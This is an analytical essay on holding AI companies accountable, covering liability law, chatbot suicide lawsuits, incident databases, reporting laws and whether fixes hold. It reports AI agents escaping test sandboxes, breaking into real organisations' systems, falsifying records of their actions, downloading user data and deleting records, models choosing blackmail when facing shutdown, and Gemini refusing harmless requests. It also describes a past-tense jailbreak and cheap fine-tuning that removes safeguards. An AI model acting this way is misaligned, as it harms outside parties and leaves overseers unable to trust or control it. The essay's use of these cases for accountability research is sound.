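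The fear of losing sales can partly replace liability as a reason to test. A firm that expects a scandal to cost it more than $19 million in sales will test even if the case would never reach court. But this fear protects a firm's customers better than it protects other people. Schneier describes a lawsuit in Ontario by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, whom Google's AI summaries falsely identified as a sex offender. The people who read the summary were Google's users, and MacIsaac's injury gave them little reason to switch to another search engine.

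The example shows only that liability gives AI companies an incentive to be more careful. Managers may still misjudge the risk or care more about releasing before a rival, and none of this is evidence that liability has changed how careful companies are.

### How the law treats a repair

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an old rule in American law, stops plaintiffs from using a safety repair made after an injury to prove negligence, a defect, or the need for a warning. A court may still admit the repair for other purposes. For example, if a company says that a safeguard was impossible to build, the plaintiff can point out that the company built one after the injury.

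The official notes to the rule give two reasons for it. A repair isn't really an admission of fault, since careful people also improve things after a pure accident. And defendants might put off repairs if juries could hold the repairs against them. The second reason seems doubtful for a big AI company, which would be reckless to leave a known fault in place while millions of people used the product. Either way, under American law a fix doesn't prove that the company did wrong or compensate for any wrong it did.

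Many American courts hold that the rule limiting the use of later repairs as evidence does not cover a company's own investigation of what happened, so a jury may see a candid postmortem but not the patch. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to fix the fault and write as little as possible about it, while almost everyone else in this debate wants a full account.

Frequent updates also limit the protection. Rule 407 covers only changes made after the injury that led to the lawsuit. If a company patches its chatbot in June, the rule keeps the patch out of a case over an injury in May, but not out of one over an injury in July.

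The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. An injured person must prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm. A maker normally escapes liability if the defect arose only after the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the product was still under its control and the defect came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

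In Europe, a company can be liable for failing to supply a fix, but supplying one doesn't excuse it for earlier injuries. The directive also says that a product isn't defective merely because a better version came out later. Judges may still take a recall into account. If a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective, so companies have less to gain by withholding it.

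### The lawsuits over ChatGPT and self-harm

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking over months of conversation. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and the following month it introduced parental controls. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

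The parental controls may protect other families, but they came about five months too late for the Raines. In federal court, Rule 407 would stop the Raines from using the controls to prove that ChatGPT had been defective. But they sued in a California state court, and in 1974 the California Supreme Court held that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict product liability claims, partly because it doubted that a mass manufacturer would leave a dangerous product unchanged just to avoid creating evidence. A fix may therefore be used as evidence against OpenAI in California in a way that most of the country would not allow.

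Many other people have sued since. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide, a case that Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes as part of "mounting litigation". In July a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged that the chatbot had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide because it lacked safeguards, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The company is still facing new claims more than a year after it began adding safeguards.

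The families face three serious legal obstacles, according to an analysis published by the think tank AEI. Courts disagree about whether a chatbot is a product, which matters because product liability law may not cover a service. Many things contribute to a suicide, so causation is hard to prove in any single case. And if the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, most claims would probably fail. In the first major case of this kind, against Character.AI, the federal judge said at an early stage that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". The parties settled before any higher court could consider the question.

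### The 2026 debate about strict liability

Under ordinary negligence law, a plaintiff has to show that the company took less care than it should have. Strict liability removes that requirement. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, gives the example of someone who keeps a tiger and must pay if it hurts anyone, however strong the cage was.

In the example above, the two rules usually lead to the same result. The test costs $5 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm, so a court would probably find it negligent to skip it. The rules differ if the test costs $12 million. A reasonable firm would skip it under either rule, but if the system then failed, the victims would bear the loss under negligence, while under strict liability the firm would have to pay them. Under strict liability, victims also don't have to find out what happened inside the company,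 which is often the hardest part of a claim involving AI.

A series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems made the idea prominent in 2026. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. American courts have long imposed strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities, and Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs among them because no one can fully remove the risk it creates. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that strict liability would be fair because it would move the risk from society to the companies that expect the revenue. Around the end of September, senators from both parties called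 for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, thinks strict liability could do more harm than good. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes him as saying that courts see the injured person but cannot see all the people an AI system helps. Suppose a medical chatbot earns its maker $4 million and is worth another $30 million to its users, but will cause $10 million of harm that no test can prevent. If the maker has to pay for all the harm, it loses $6 million and withdraws the product, even though society was better off with it. The maker could instead raise its prices, since users who gain $30 million could afford to cover the loss. That works less well if the benefits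 go mostly to people who never pay, or if a rival abroad ignores the law.

Schneier is less troubled by the prospect of withdrawals. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, and he thinks the ruling could be devastating for the feature. He cites tests that found mistakes in about 10 percent of summaries. From this he calculates 16,000 errors a second, though the true figure must be lower because not every search produces a summary. He thinks users and people like MacIsaac would benefit if liability forced Google to make serious errors very rare.

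Kahn also warns that strict liability might curtail open-source AI, presumably because people who give a model away have no income from it to pay damages. Kahn adds that it might push AI companies to compete with their own customers, perhaps because a company that must pay for every misuse of its model would rather control how people use it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, strongly supports liability. But in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) complains that some investors call for liability as if it were a reason not to regulate. The table of invented figures suggests he has a point, since a regulator can order the $5 million test even if victims wouldn't sue or the firm couldn't pay them.

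Strict liability separates what a company deserves from what deters it. The company has to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. That may be a sensible way to share losses, but it cannot be what the company deserves. Western criminal law, by contrast, generally reserves punishment for people who were at fault, so anyone who wants AI executives to face blame still has to prove what they knew and what they ignored.

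### Liability and secrecy

The usual objection is that companies threatened with lawsuits will hide what they know, as pilots tend to do when they expect punishment. They may also avoid looking for harm. This would weaken deterrence as well as learning, because companies aren't penalized for harm that stays hidden.

To encourage disclosure, the law could shield an employee who raises a concern, or stop plaintiffs from using a prompt safety report as proof of fault, and still make the company pay for the injury. It could also increase the damages when a company hides a failure. Governments can also require disclosure. Kahn reports that Anthropic told governments about two incidents months after they happened, and that in October 2026 the White House then ordered leading AI companies to reveal any known cases of AI agents going rogue and to help those affected repair the damage. Anthropic seems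 to have found the incidents only recently in its own logs, so fear of lawsuits may not explain the delay.

Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose documents they would not publish voluntarily. But they often end in a private settlement, and then the public learns little. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* notes that the terms of the two companies' settlements with five families are confidential. A family may need the money or want privacy, and has every right to settle, but a settlement can keep the people best placed to explain what went wrong from speaking publicly.

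### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Megan Garcia's family was one of those five. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, took his own life in February 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot, and she sued that October. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) describes the safety changes that followed the lawsuits, including messages directing users to mental health resources and the ban on open-ended chats for under-18s. These changes are some evidence that liability prompts fixes, although senators and regulators were also pressing the company. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued the company in January, the same month the settlements became public.

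Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million and reports that the company blamed high development costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that also mentions "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Lawsuits were therefore a factor, though not clearly the main one.

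Bankruptcy automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company. In May, it paused a suit by voice actors against the AI start-up Lovo, which declared $245,224 in assets, as Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports. People with unsettled claims usually rank as unsecured creditors, behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. State enforcement actions can generally continue, but a state that wins money has to wait with other creditors to collect it.

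The sale leaves claimants with less to pursue. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that it asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, which normally means the buyer can run the chatbots without inheriting the lawsuits. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names two winning bidders. Smirks and Pangs would take over the platform for a bid worth over $32 million, and Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash part of the larger bid as $24.7 million. Together the bids come to roughly $52 million, which may not cover the debts even before legal fees.

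The chief executive called the sale "a successful outcome for all of our stakeholders", but the announcement does not mention people with injury claims. A court hearing on the sales is due on 7 and 8 December. Whether those claimants receive anything, and how much, depends on how the court later divides the proceeds. The five families who settled may be in a better position, because Google settled alongside Character.AI and can pay. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the settlement money the families have received.

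CNN reports that the company's two founders had returned to Google, and that the chief executive who arrived in 2025 to improve the company's reputation for safety joined Disney a month before the filing. Nothing suggests that these moves were improper, but they show how poorly a claim against a company reaches the individuals who made its decisions. This should concern retributivists more than it concerns economists.

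The objection that firms may be unable to pay is therefore strong, and inability to pay also weakens deterrence. In the invented example, a firm with only $15 million skips the test because it cannot lose more than it has. Compulsory insurance would help because an insurer with $40 million at stake has reason to demand the test, if it can judge the risk of a technology that changes every few months.

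### Compensation without fault

Another reply is to compensate victims without relying on the defendant. Since 1988, the United States has compensated people injured by certain vaccines from a fund paid for by a small tax on each dose. Claimants don't have to prove that a manufacturer was careless. Congress set up the scheme partly because lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market, which is the danger McGinnis sees for AI. New Zealand goes much further. Since 1974, it has covered nearly all accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return it bars most lawsuits for compensation.

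A fund for AI injuries could collect money from every maker in advance, so a victim's payment wouldn't depend on whether one company survived. It could also pay when nobody can establish which system or decision caused the harm. Danaher mentions a European Commission report that distinguishes a compensation gap, where no one pays, from a culpability gap, where no one is to blame, and a fund closes only the first.

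Such a fund could also weaken deterrence if every maker contributed the same amount. In the example, a flat levy of $3 million would not change the firm's choice, because the firm pays it whether or not it tests. A $10 million levy charged only on untested systems would make the firm test, even if it had just $15 million. This kind of fund would need a regulator to inspect the tests.

Suicide claims would be hard to decide because a fund would still have to determine whether the chatbot contributed to the death. Families would also lose the chance to accuse the company in open court, unless the law also let them sue or let the fund recover its payments from reckless makers. For many families, that chance is smaller than it sounds. Garcia's case ended without a trial, and if a fund had investigated her son's death and published its findings, the public might have learned more about the company's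 decisions than it did from her lawsuit.

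## Whether incident reports and databases make anyone answer

Lawsuits over AI harm often end in confidential settlements, so most of what the public knows about AI failures comes from journalists. Volunteers and researchers have gathered thousands of news stories into incident databases, hoping that developers will learn from one another's mistakes. Some governments also require companies to report serious failures. Both kinds of record can preserve facts that would otherwise be lost when a company quietly patches its system. But a failure can be recorded without anyone having to answer for it before what Bovens calls a forum.

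### How the databases collect cases

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database (AIID) with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI, a body of technology companies and civil society groups. He modeled it on aviation, which became much safer partly by sharing details of its accidents. The AIID covers alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment that involve AI systems. Anyone can submit a news story, and editors review it before adding it. By September 2026 the incident numbers had reached 1,697. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also relies on public sources. Its volunteers add a summary of each case and some analysis of the causes.

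One recent AIID entry concerns Rebecca Green, an Australian patient who let her urologist use AI to transcribe an appointment. The software falsely recorded that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The entry links to a story by the Australian broadcaster ABC. Such a story can establish what happened to one patient, but an engineer trying to prevent the next error would want to know how often and under what conditions the software invents things, and a regulator would want to know whether the maker had seen the problem before. Reporters can rarely find this out because the company holds the evidence.

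Coverage is also patchy. Newspapers prefer surprising or controversial cases, nearly all the AIID's stories are in English, and a handful of people have submitted hundreds of reports each. One of these people told researchers that they stopped looking for stories about an incident when they ran out of time or the articles added nothing new. Coverage therefore varies widely between collections. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, 141 from AIAAIC and only 47 from the AIID. In 112 cases, the available reports weren't enough to judge what kind of harm the individual child had suffered.

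Incident databases are not a sound basis for judging which company has the worst record or whether failures are becoming more common. But even entries with little detail can matter later. Once a database lists several cases of transcription software inventing medical facts, a company that sells such software can't easily claim that the next case was unforeseeable.

### Who responded to 962 incidents

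Since 2023 the AIID's editors have tagged reports that contain an official response from a system's developer or its deployer, the organisation that put it to use. They hoped companies would explain their failures, as many do after a cybersecurity breach. For *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) downloaded the whole database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They sorted the incidents by who had built the system, who had deployed it and who had been harmed, then analysed all 638 reports about the 48 incidents that had at least one tagged response.

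The editors had tagged 163 reports, but only five met the database's own definition of an official response. (One passage of the paper gives the total as 64, but 163 fits its percentages.) None seemed to have come to the database directly from a company. Microsoft had published a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. The company behind a security robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy had released its first "Field Incident Report". Google had admitted that its Gemini chatbot was producing historically inaccurate pictures. The companies said they would learn from these failures but, according to Richards and colleagues, didn't say what they were learning or what they would do differently.

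Most of the other tagged reports quoted a company's reply to a journalist or recorded the reactions of victims, parents and legislators. The companies often blamed a customer or supplier. For example, when a hospital found that an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could tailor it.

Richards and colleagues also found no more accountability when the responsible party was identifiable. A single known organisation had both built and deployed the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4 percent of all incidents and 29 percent of those with a response.

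That comparison needs care because a company that nobody can identify cannot issue a statement. The tags in the second group record other people's demands for action. In one case, students at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. The database holds 21 tagged responses to it, which cover parents organising meetings, the police opening an investigation and members of Congress reintroducing a bill. A 14-year-old student and her mother lobbied in Washington. The case had an active forum but no known maker to answer to it. This was roughly the opposite of OpenAI's position in April 2025, when the company gave a fairly full account to nobody in particular. The figures show that the public can make strong demands without a known culprit, and that people often get no answer even when they know whom to ask. They do not show that knowing whom to ask makes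 an answer less likely.

Legal power seems to matter more. Of the incidents that drew a response, Richards and colleagues found seven in which a company had harmed users of a system it both built and ran. Public authorities held the company to account in three of these, partly under existing trading and data laws. In the other four, the response was mostly insubstantial, such as acknowledging the incident or temporarily disabling a feature. The victim's status may matter too. Microsoft wrote a blog post about Tay, but it began an official inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed another organisation.

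These patterns come from a very small group of cases. Editors applied the tag inconsistently, and a company may have answered its critics where no contributor to the database looked. Richards and colleagues say their figures describe the AIID, not AI harm in general.

### What followed 1,060 incidents

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) looked more broadly for anything that anyone had done in response to an incident, from protesting to changing the law. They covered all 1,060 complete entries submitted to the AIAAIC repository before December 2024. They studied 200 incidents by hand and identified ten types of action. They then had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, read the summary and linked articles for every incident and mark which types of action had occurred. An incident can appear in several rows of the table.

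| What followed | Incidents | Share | Who mostly did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the company or user responsible | 541 | 51% | AI companies |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% | Regulators and other public bodies |
| Legal action | 176 | 17% | Affected people and advocacy groups |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11% | AI companies |
| Fine, criminal charge, dismissal or other penalty | 114 | 11% | Regulators and other public bodies |
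| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% | AI companies |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% | The general public |
| New law or policy | 79 | 7% | Regulators and other public bodies |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% | AI companies |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4% | AI companies |

The figure for statements is an upper limit on voluntary explanations, because it includes denials. Tesla, for instance, faced a lawsuit over a crash and released the car's logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. The cases closest to accountability in Bovens's sense are the about one in five in which a public body investigated and the about one in ten in which one imposed a penalty. Xiao and colleagues also found that cases brought by regulators were far more likely to have concrete consequences than those brought by private parties.

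Design changes look surprisingly rare for an industry that can update its products overnight. Companies may well change their systems much more often than reported, since reporters are unlikely to hear about unannounced patches. The figure for compensation could also be too low, because settlements often come years after the first story.

Errors in the model's coding add further doubt. When Xiao and colleagues compared the model with human coders on 200 incidents, it was right about the actions 87 percent of the time and about who had taken them 79 percent of the time. Errors of that size hardly affect the finding that statements are common, but they could distort the counts for rarer categories. If the model wrongly detected compensation in 3 percent of the incidents that had none, about 30 of the 65 cases it counted would be false. It may also have missed real cases.

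Xiao and colleagues conclude that responses to AI harm are mostly early and symbolic, but their first reading of the entries suggests a somewhat less bleak picture. They identified 671 of the 1,060 incidents as having some tangible result, such as a refund, a redesign or a productive investigation. Such results are common, at least in cases that reach the press, but they seldom help the person who was harmed.

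### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

In aviation, the record of accidents comes from official investigators rather than newspapers. Alongside the confidential scheme for reporting hazards, the United States has the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and selected accidents in other kinds of transport. The board is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration and writes no safety rules, so it can criticise the regulator as freely as it criticises manufacturers. It can also compel people to hand over evidence. Manufacturers and airlines supply engineers who know the equipment, but they may not send lawyers or insurers, and the board alone decides what caused the accident.

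The board publishes its findings and recommendations. It can't force anyone to follow the recommendations, but it tracks each one and publicly rates the recipient's reply as acceptable or unacceptable. The Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to any recommendation addressed to the department.

Federal law keeps the board's report out of lawsuits for damages. Claimants can still use the facts its investigators collected, but they have to prove fault themselves. This gives a manufacturer's engineers less reason to hold back when they discuss causes, and it leaves the courts free to decide who pays. Rule 407, by contrast, prevents a company's repair from being used to prove fault but often doesn't protect its investigation.

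The board has shown what this approach can do for AI. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The board found that the human operator, who was supposed to be watching the road, had been distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, and criticised Arizona's oversight of testing. Its report disclosed that the software made no allowance for people crossing a road outside a pedestrian crossing. The researcher Carl Macrae later used the public reports on the crash to identify 24 sources of risk. Richards and colleagues cite his study as an unusual example of learning in depth from an AI failure, and note that most incidents in the AIID have had no such investigation.

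While the board was investigating, Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family and prosecutors considered criminal charges. The prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the operator eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. So the investigation did not prevent compensation or punishment. But the board had found causes at both the company and a state government, and only the operator was convicted. Someone who thinks managers should face blame would find the board's report much more satisfactory than the outcome in court.

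### Laws that require reports

No AI regulator has an investigator like the NTSB, but several governments have begun to require incident reports. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and medical devices. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to "frontier" models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. Illinois has also passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

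| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | Largely the same kinds of incident as in California |
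| Deadline | 15 days, 10 for a death, and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | The national authority that supervises the market, which informs the European Commission | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Must the company tell the people harmed? | No | No | No |
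| When it applies | 2 August 2026 on paper, but later in practice | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

The European date is misleading because Article 73 will have little to apply to until the rules for high-risk systems take effect. In 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone those rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A separate part of the Act already requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

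Article 73 requires a company to investigate a serious incident and correct the system. But until the company has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. Retraining a model or deleting a faulty version can destroy evidence. The simplest way to allow quick fixes without weakening accountability is to keep an untouched copy of the version that failed.

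California set its threshold very high. According to the Assembly's analysis of the bill, catastrophic risks are those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The flattering version of ChatGPT would not have met that threshold, and neither would most of the failures in the AIID.

Few people outside government will see the reports companies make. The law exempts them from public records requests (CounselStack). The state may pass them to legislators, the governor or the federal government, but officials must first weigh risks such as the exposure of trade secrets. Even legislators may receive redacted versions (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without company names.

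Large developers face a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and the state's attorney general can seek it in court. But the penalty is for breaking the Act's own rules, for example by failing to report. A company that causes a disaster and reports it on time has complied with the reporting rule, and anyone who wants it to answer for the disaster has to use another law.

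None of the three laws requires a company to notify the people it harmed, an omission a restorative theorist would notice first. Adding such a duty would not be hard. European privacy law already requires organisations to tell people about a data breach that puts them at high risk, except where contacting each person would take disproportionate effort.

### The security-test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The models escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible.

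OpenAI investigated with help from the security firm CrowdStrike and invited in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the outside researchers published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026).

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. The company gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the AI agents had done. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. Anyone investigating an AI agent has to allow for such falsification,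 because the transcript is usually the main evidence.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the analysis except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The limits on scope mattered more, because the three researchers concentrated on a single week in July and did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or how it planned to prevent another.

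The most important human failure came earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that in late May one of the company's teams noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet. When a related security problem arose on 5 July, the leaders handling it did not grasp what that meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI deserves credit for admitting the failure, but the outsiders studied the agents, so the public relies mainly on OpenAI's account of what the people in charge did.

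The Hugging Face case led Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic found the incidents by 24 July, began notifying the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making the model behave as intended.

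In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment, explaining away evidence that their targets were real and recklessly pursuing their task despite the risk of harm. It also disclosed that one model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, neither of which appeared in the July account. It had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that it had missed in its first search.

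Anthropic found those transcripts while preparing material for METR, which had agreed to investigate, so the prospect of outside scrutiny improved the record before METR had reported anything. Anthropic's change of mind also shows why a company's first account shouldn't settle the matter. The July version was quick and detailed, but too generous to the company's own model. If an operational failure had been the whole explanation, closing the internet connection would have fixed most of the problem.

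METR's agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and allows employees to share confidential information, which is considerably more than it had at OpenAI. Still, both companies chose their investigator and agreed the terms with it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against users' intentions. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. Unlike the NTSB, which can demand equivalent access to an aircraft, METR needs the developer's permission.

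An investigator with authority over the whole industry could also look for shared causes. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that incidents at all three companies involved one supplier of security tests. Anthropic says its supplier, Irregular, built all four of the tests in question. OpenAI describes the test behind the Hugging Face breach as internal, so its connection to the supplier is less clear. The supplier can't be the only explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Claude took unauthorised actions online during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

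Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who work on AI governance, argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. This claim is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face had announced the breach before OpenAI knew its own models were involved. But it fits Anthropic's case well, because the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing.

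California's new law, SB 53, did not fill the gap. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but the official spoke 16 days before the outside researchers described the falsified transcripts. That evidence might not have changed the answer, because the researchers thought the agents were trying to fool an automated scoring system rather than people, but the state did not have it. Later in August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The White House's order in October made disclosure less voluntary for the leading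 companies, but only after these cases were public.

The organisations whose systems the models entered received more than most people harmed by AI do. OpenAI (2026) worked with Hugging Face on the investigation, contributed to its postmortem, and gave it access to a programme that offers security teams more capable models. It also told the owners of other affected services what had happened. Anthropic offered repair help to the organisations it reached, and by September it had notified all the affected parties. Neither company announced compensation. Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, which suggests the response met at least some of his company's needs.

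This fits the tentative finding by Richards and colleagues that organisations get fuller responses than individual users. Hugging Face had security staff who could detect the intrusion and reconstruct what had happened, and it could disclose the intrusion publicly before OpenAI did. The people whose data Claude downloaded had none of these advantages and depend on the company that held their data to pass on what Anthropic told it.

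## Whether patches and retraining stop a failure from recurring

A company can report a failure promptly, describe its fix in detail and then see the same failure again. Defenders of the forward-looking position should worry about this most, because they have little else to point to if the correction doesn't hold. The record so far is mixed. xAI's chatbot Grok has failed repeatedly after fixes, and some carmakers' software fixes have fallen short, but other fixes have made dangerous answers measurably rarer.

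### How fixes fail

In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised, removed the label and said it was working on longer-term improvements, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces. In January 2018 Wired reported testing the app with more than 40,000 pictures of animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". The New York Times ran a smaller test in May 2023. The app still couldn't find gorillas, and it also failed on baboons and orangutans, which it had found in Wired's test. Google told the newspaper that the benefit of such labels did not outweigh the risk of harm. That was the last widely reported check, so the app may have changed since.

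This fix stopped the insult from recurring because the app could no longer use the word. But blocking the label left open whether the underlying software still confused Black people with apes, and it removed the easiest way for anyone outside Google to find out. Two former employees told the Times that Google had trained the system on too few photographs of Black people. If they were right, the same shortage could cause other mistakes that blocking a label would not prevent.

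A fix can also block one wording of a request but not others. In 2024, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion gave GPT-4o a standard set of harmful requests, and it complied with 1 percent of them. They rewrote the requests in the past tense, asking how people used to make a weapon instead of how to make one. With 20 attempts at each request, they got harmful answers to 88 percent. Adding past-tense examples to an older model's training largely fixed this weakness, but the fix depended on someone first discovering that the past tense worked.

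Other fixes cause new failures. Earlier image generators tended to draw white people by default, so Google tuned its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people. In February 2024, users found that it drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms. Google said the tuning had not accounted for requests where variety made no sense, and that the model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

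Finally, later training can undo a fix. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on just ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and this removed most of its safeguards. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened them, though less. Companies often retrain their models for reasons unrelated to safety, so a fix may stop working within months.

### Training a model not to blackmail

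The most informative experiments on retraining concern a failure that Anthropic found in its own models. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, a model handling a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behavior out, mainly using Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers tested the model on three kinds of dilemma and measured how often it chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

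The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved properly. This helped surprisingly little. Training on new responses in which the assistant discussed its ethics and values, instead of merely passing over the temptation, worked much better.

In the last, quite different dataset, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. For example, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. The assistant gives a careful answer based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

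| Extra training | Amount of text | Harmful choices in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with ethical reasoning | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

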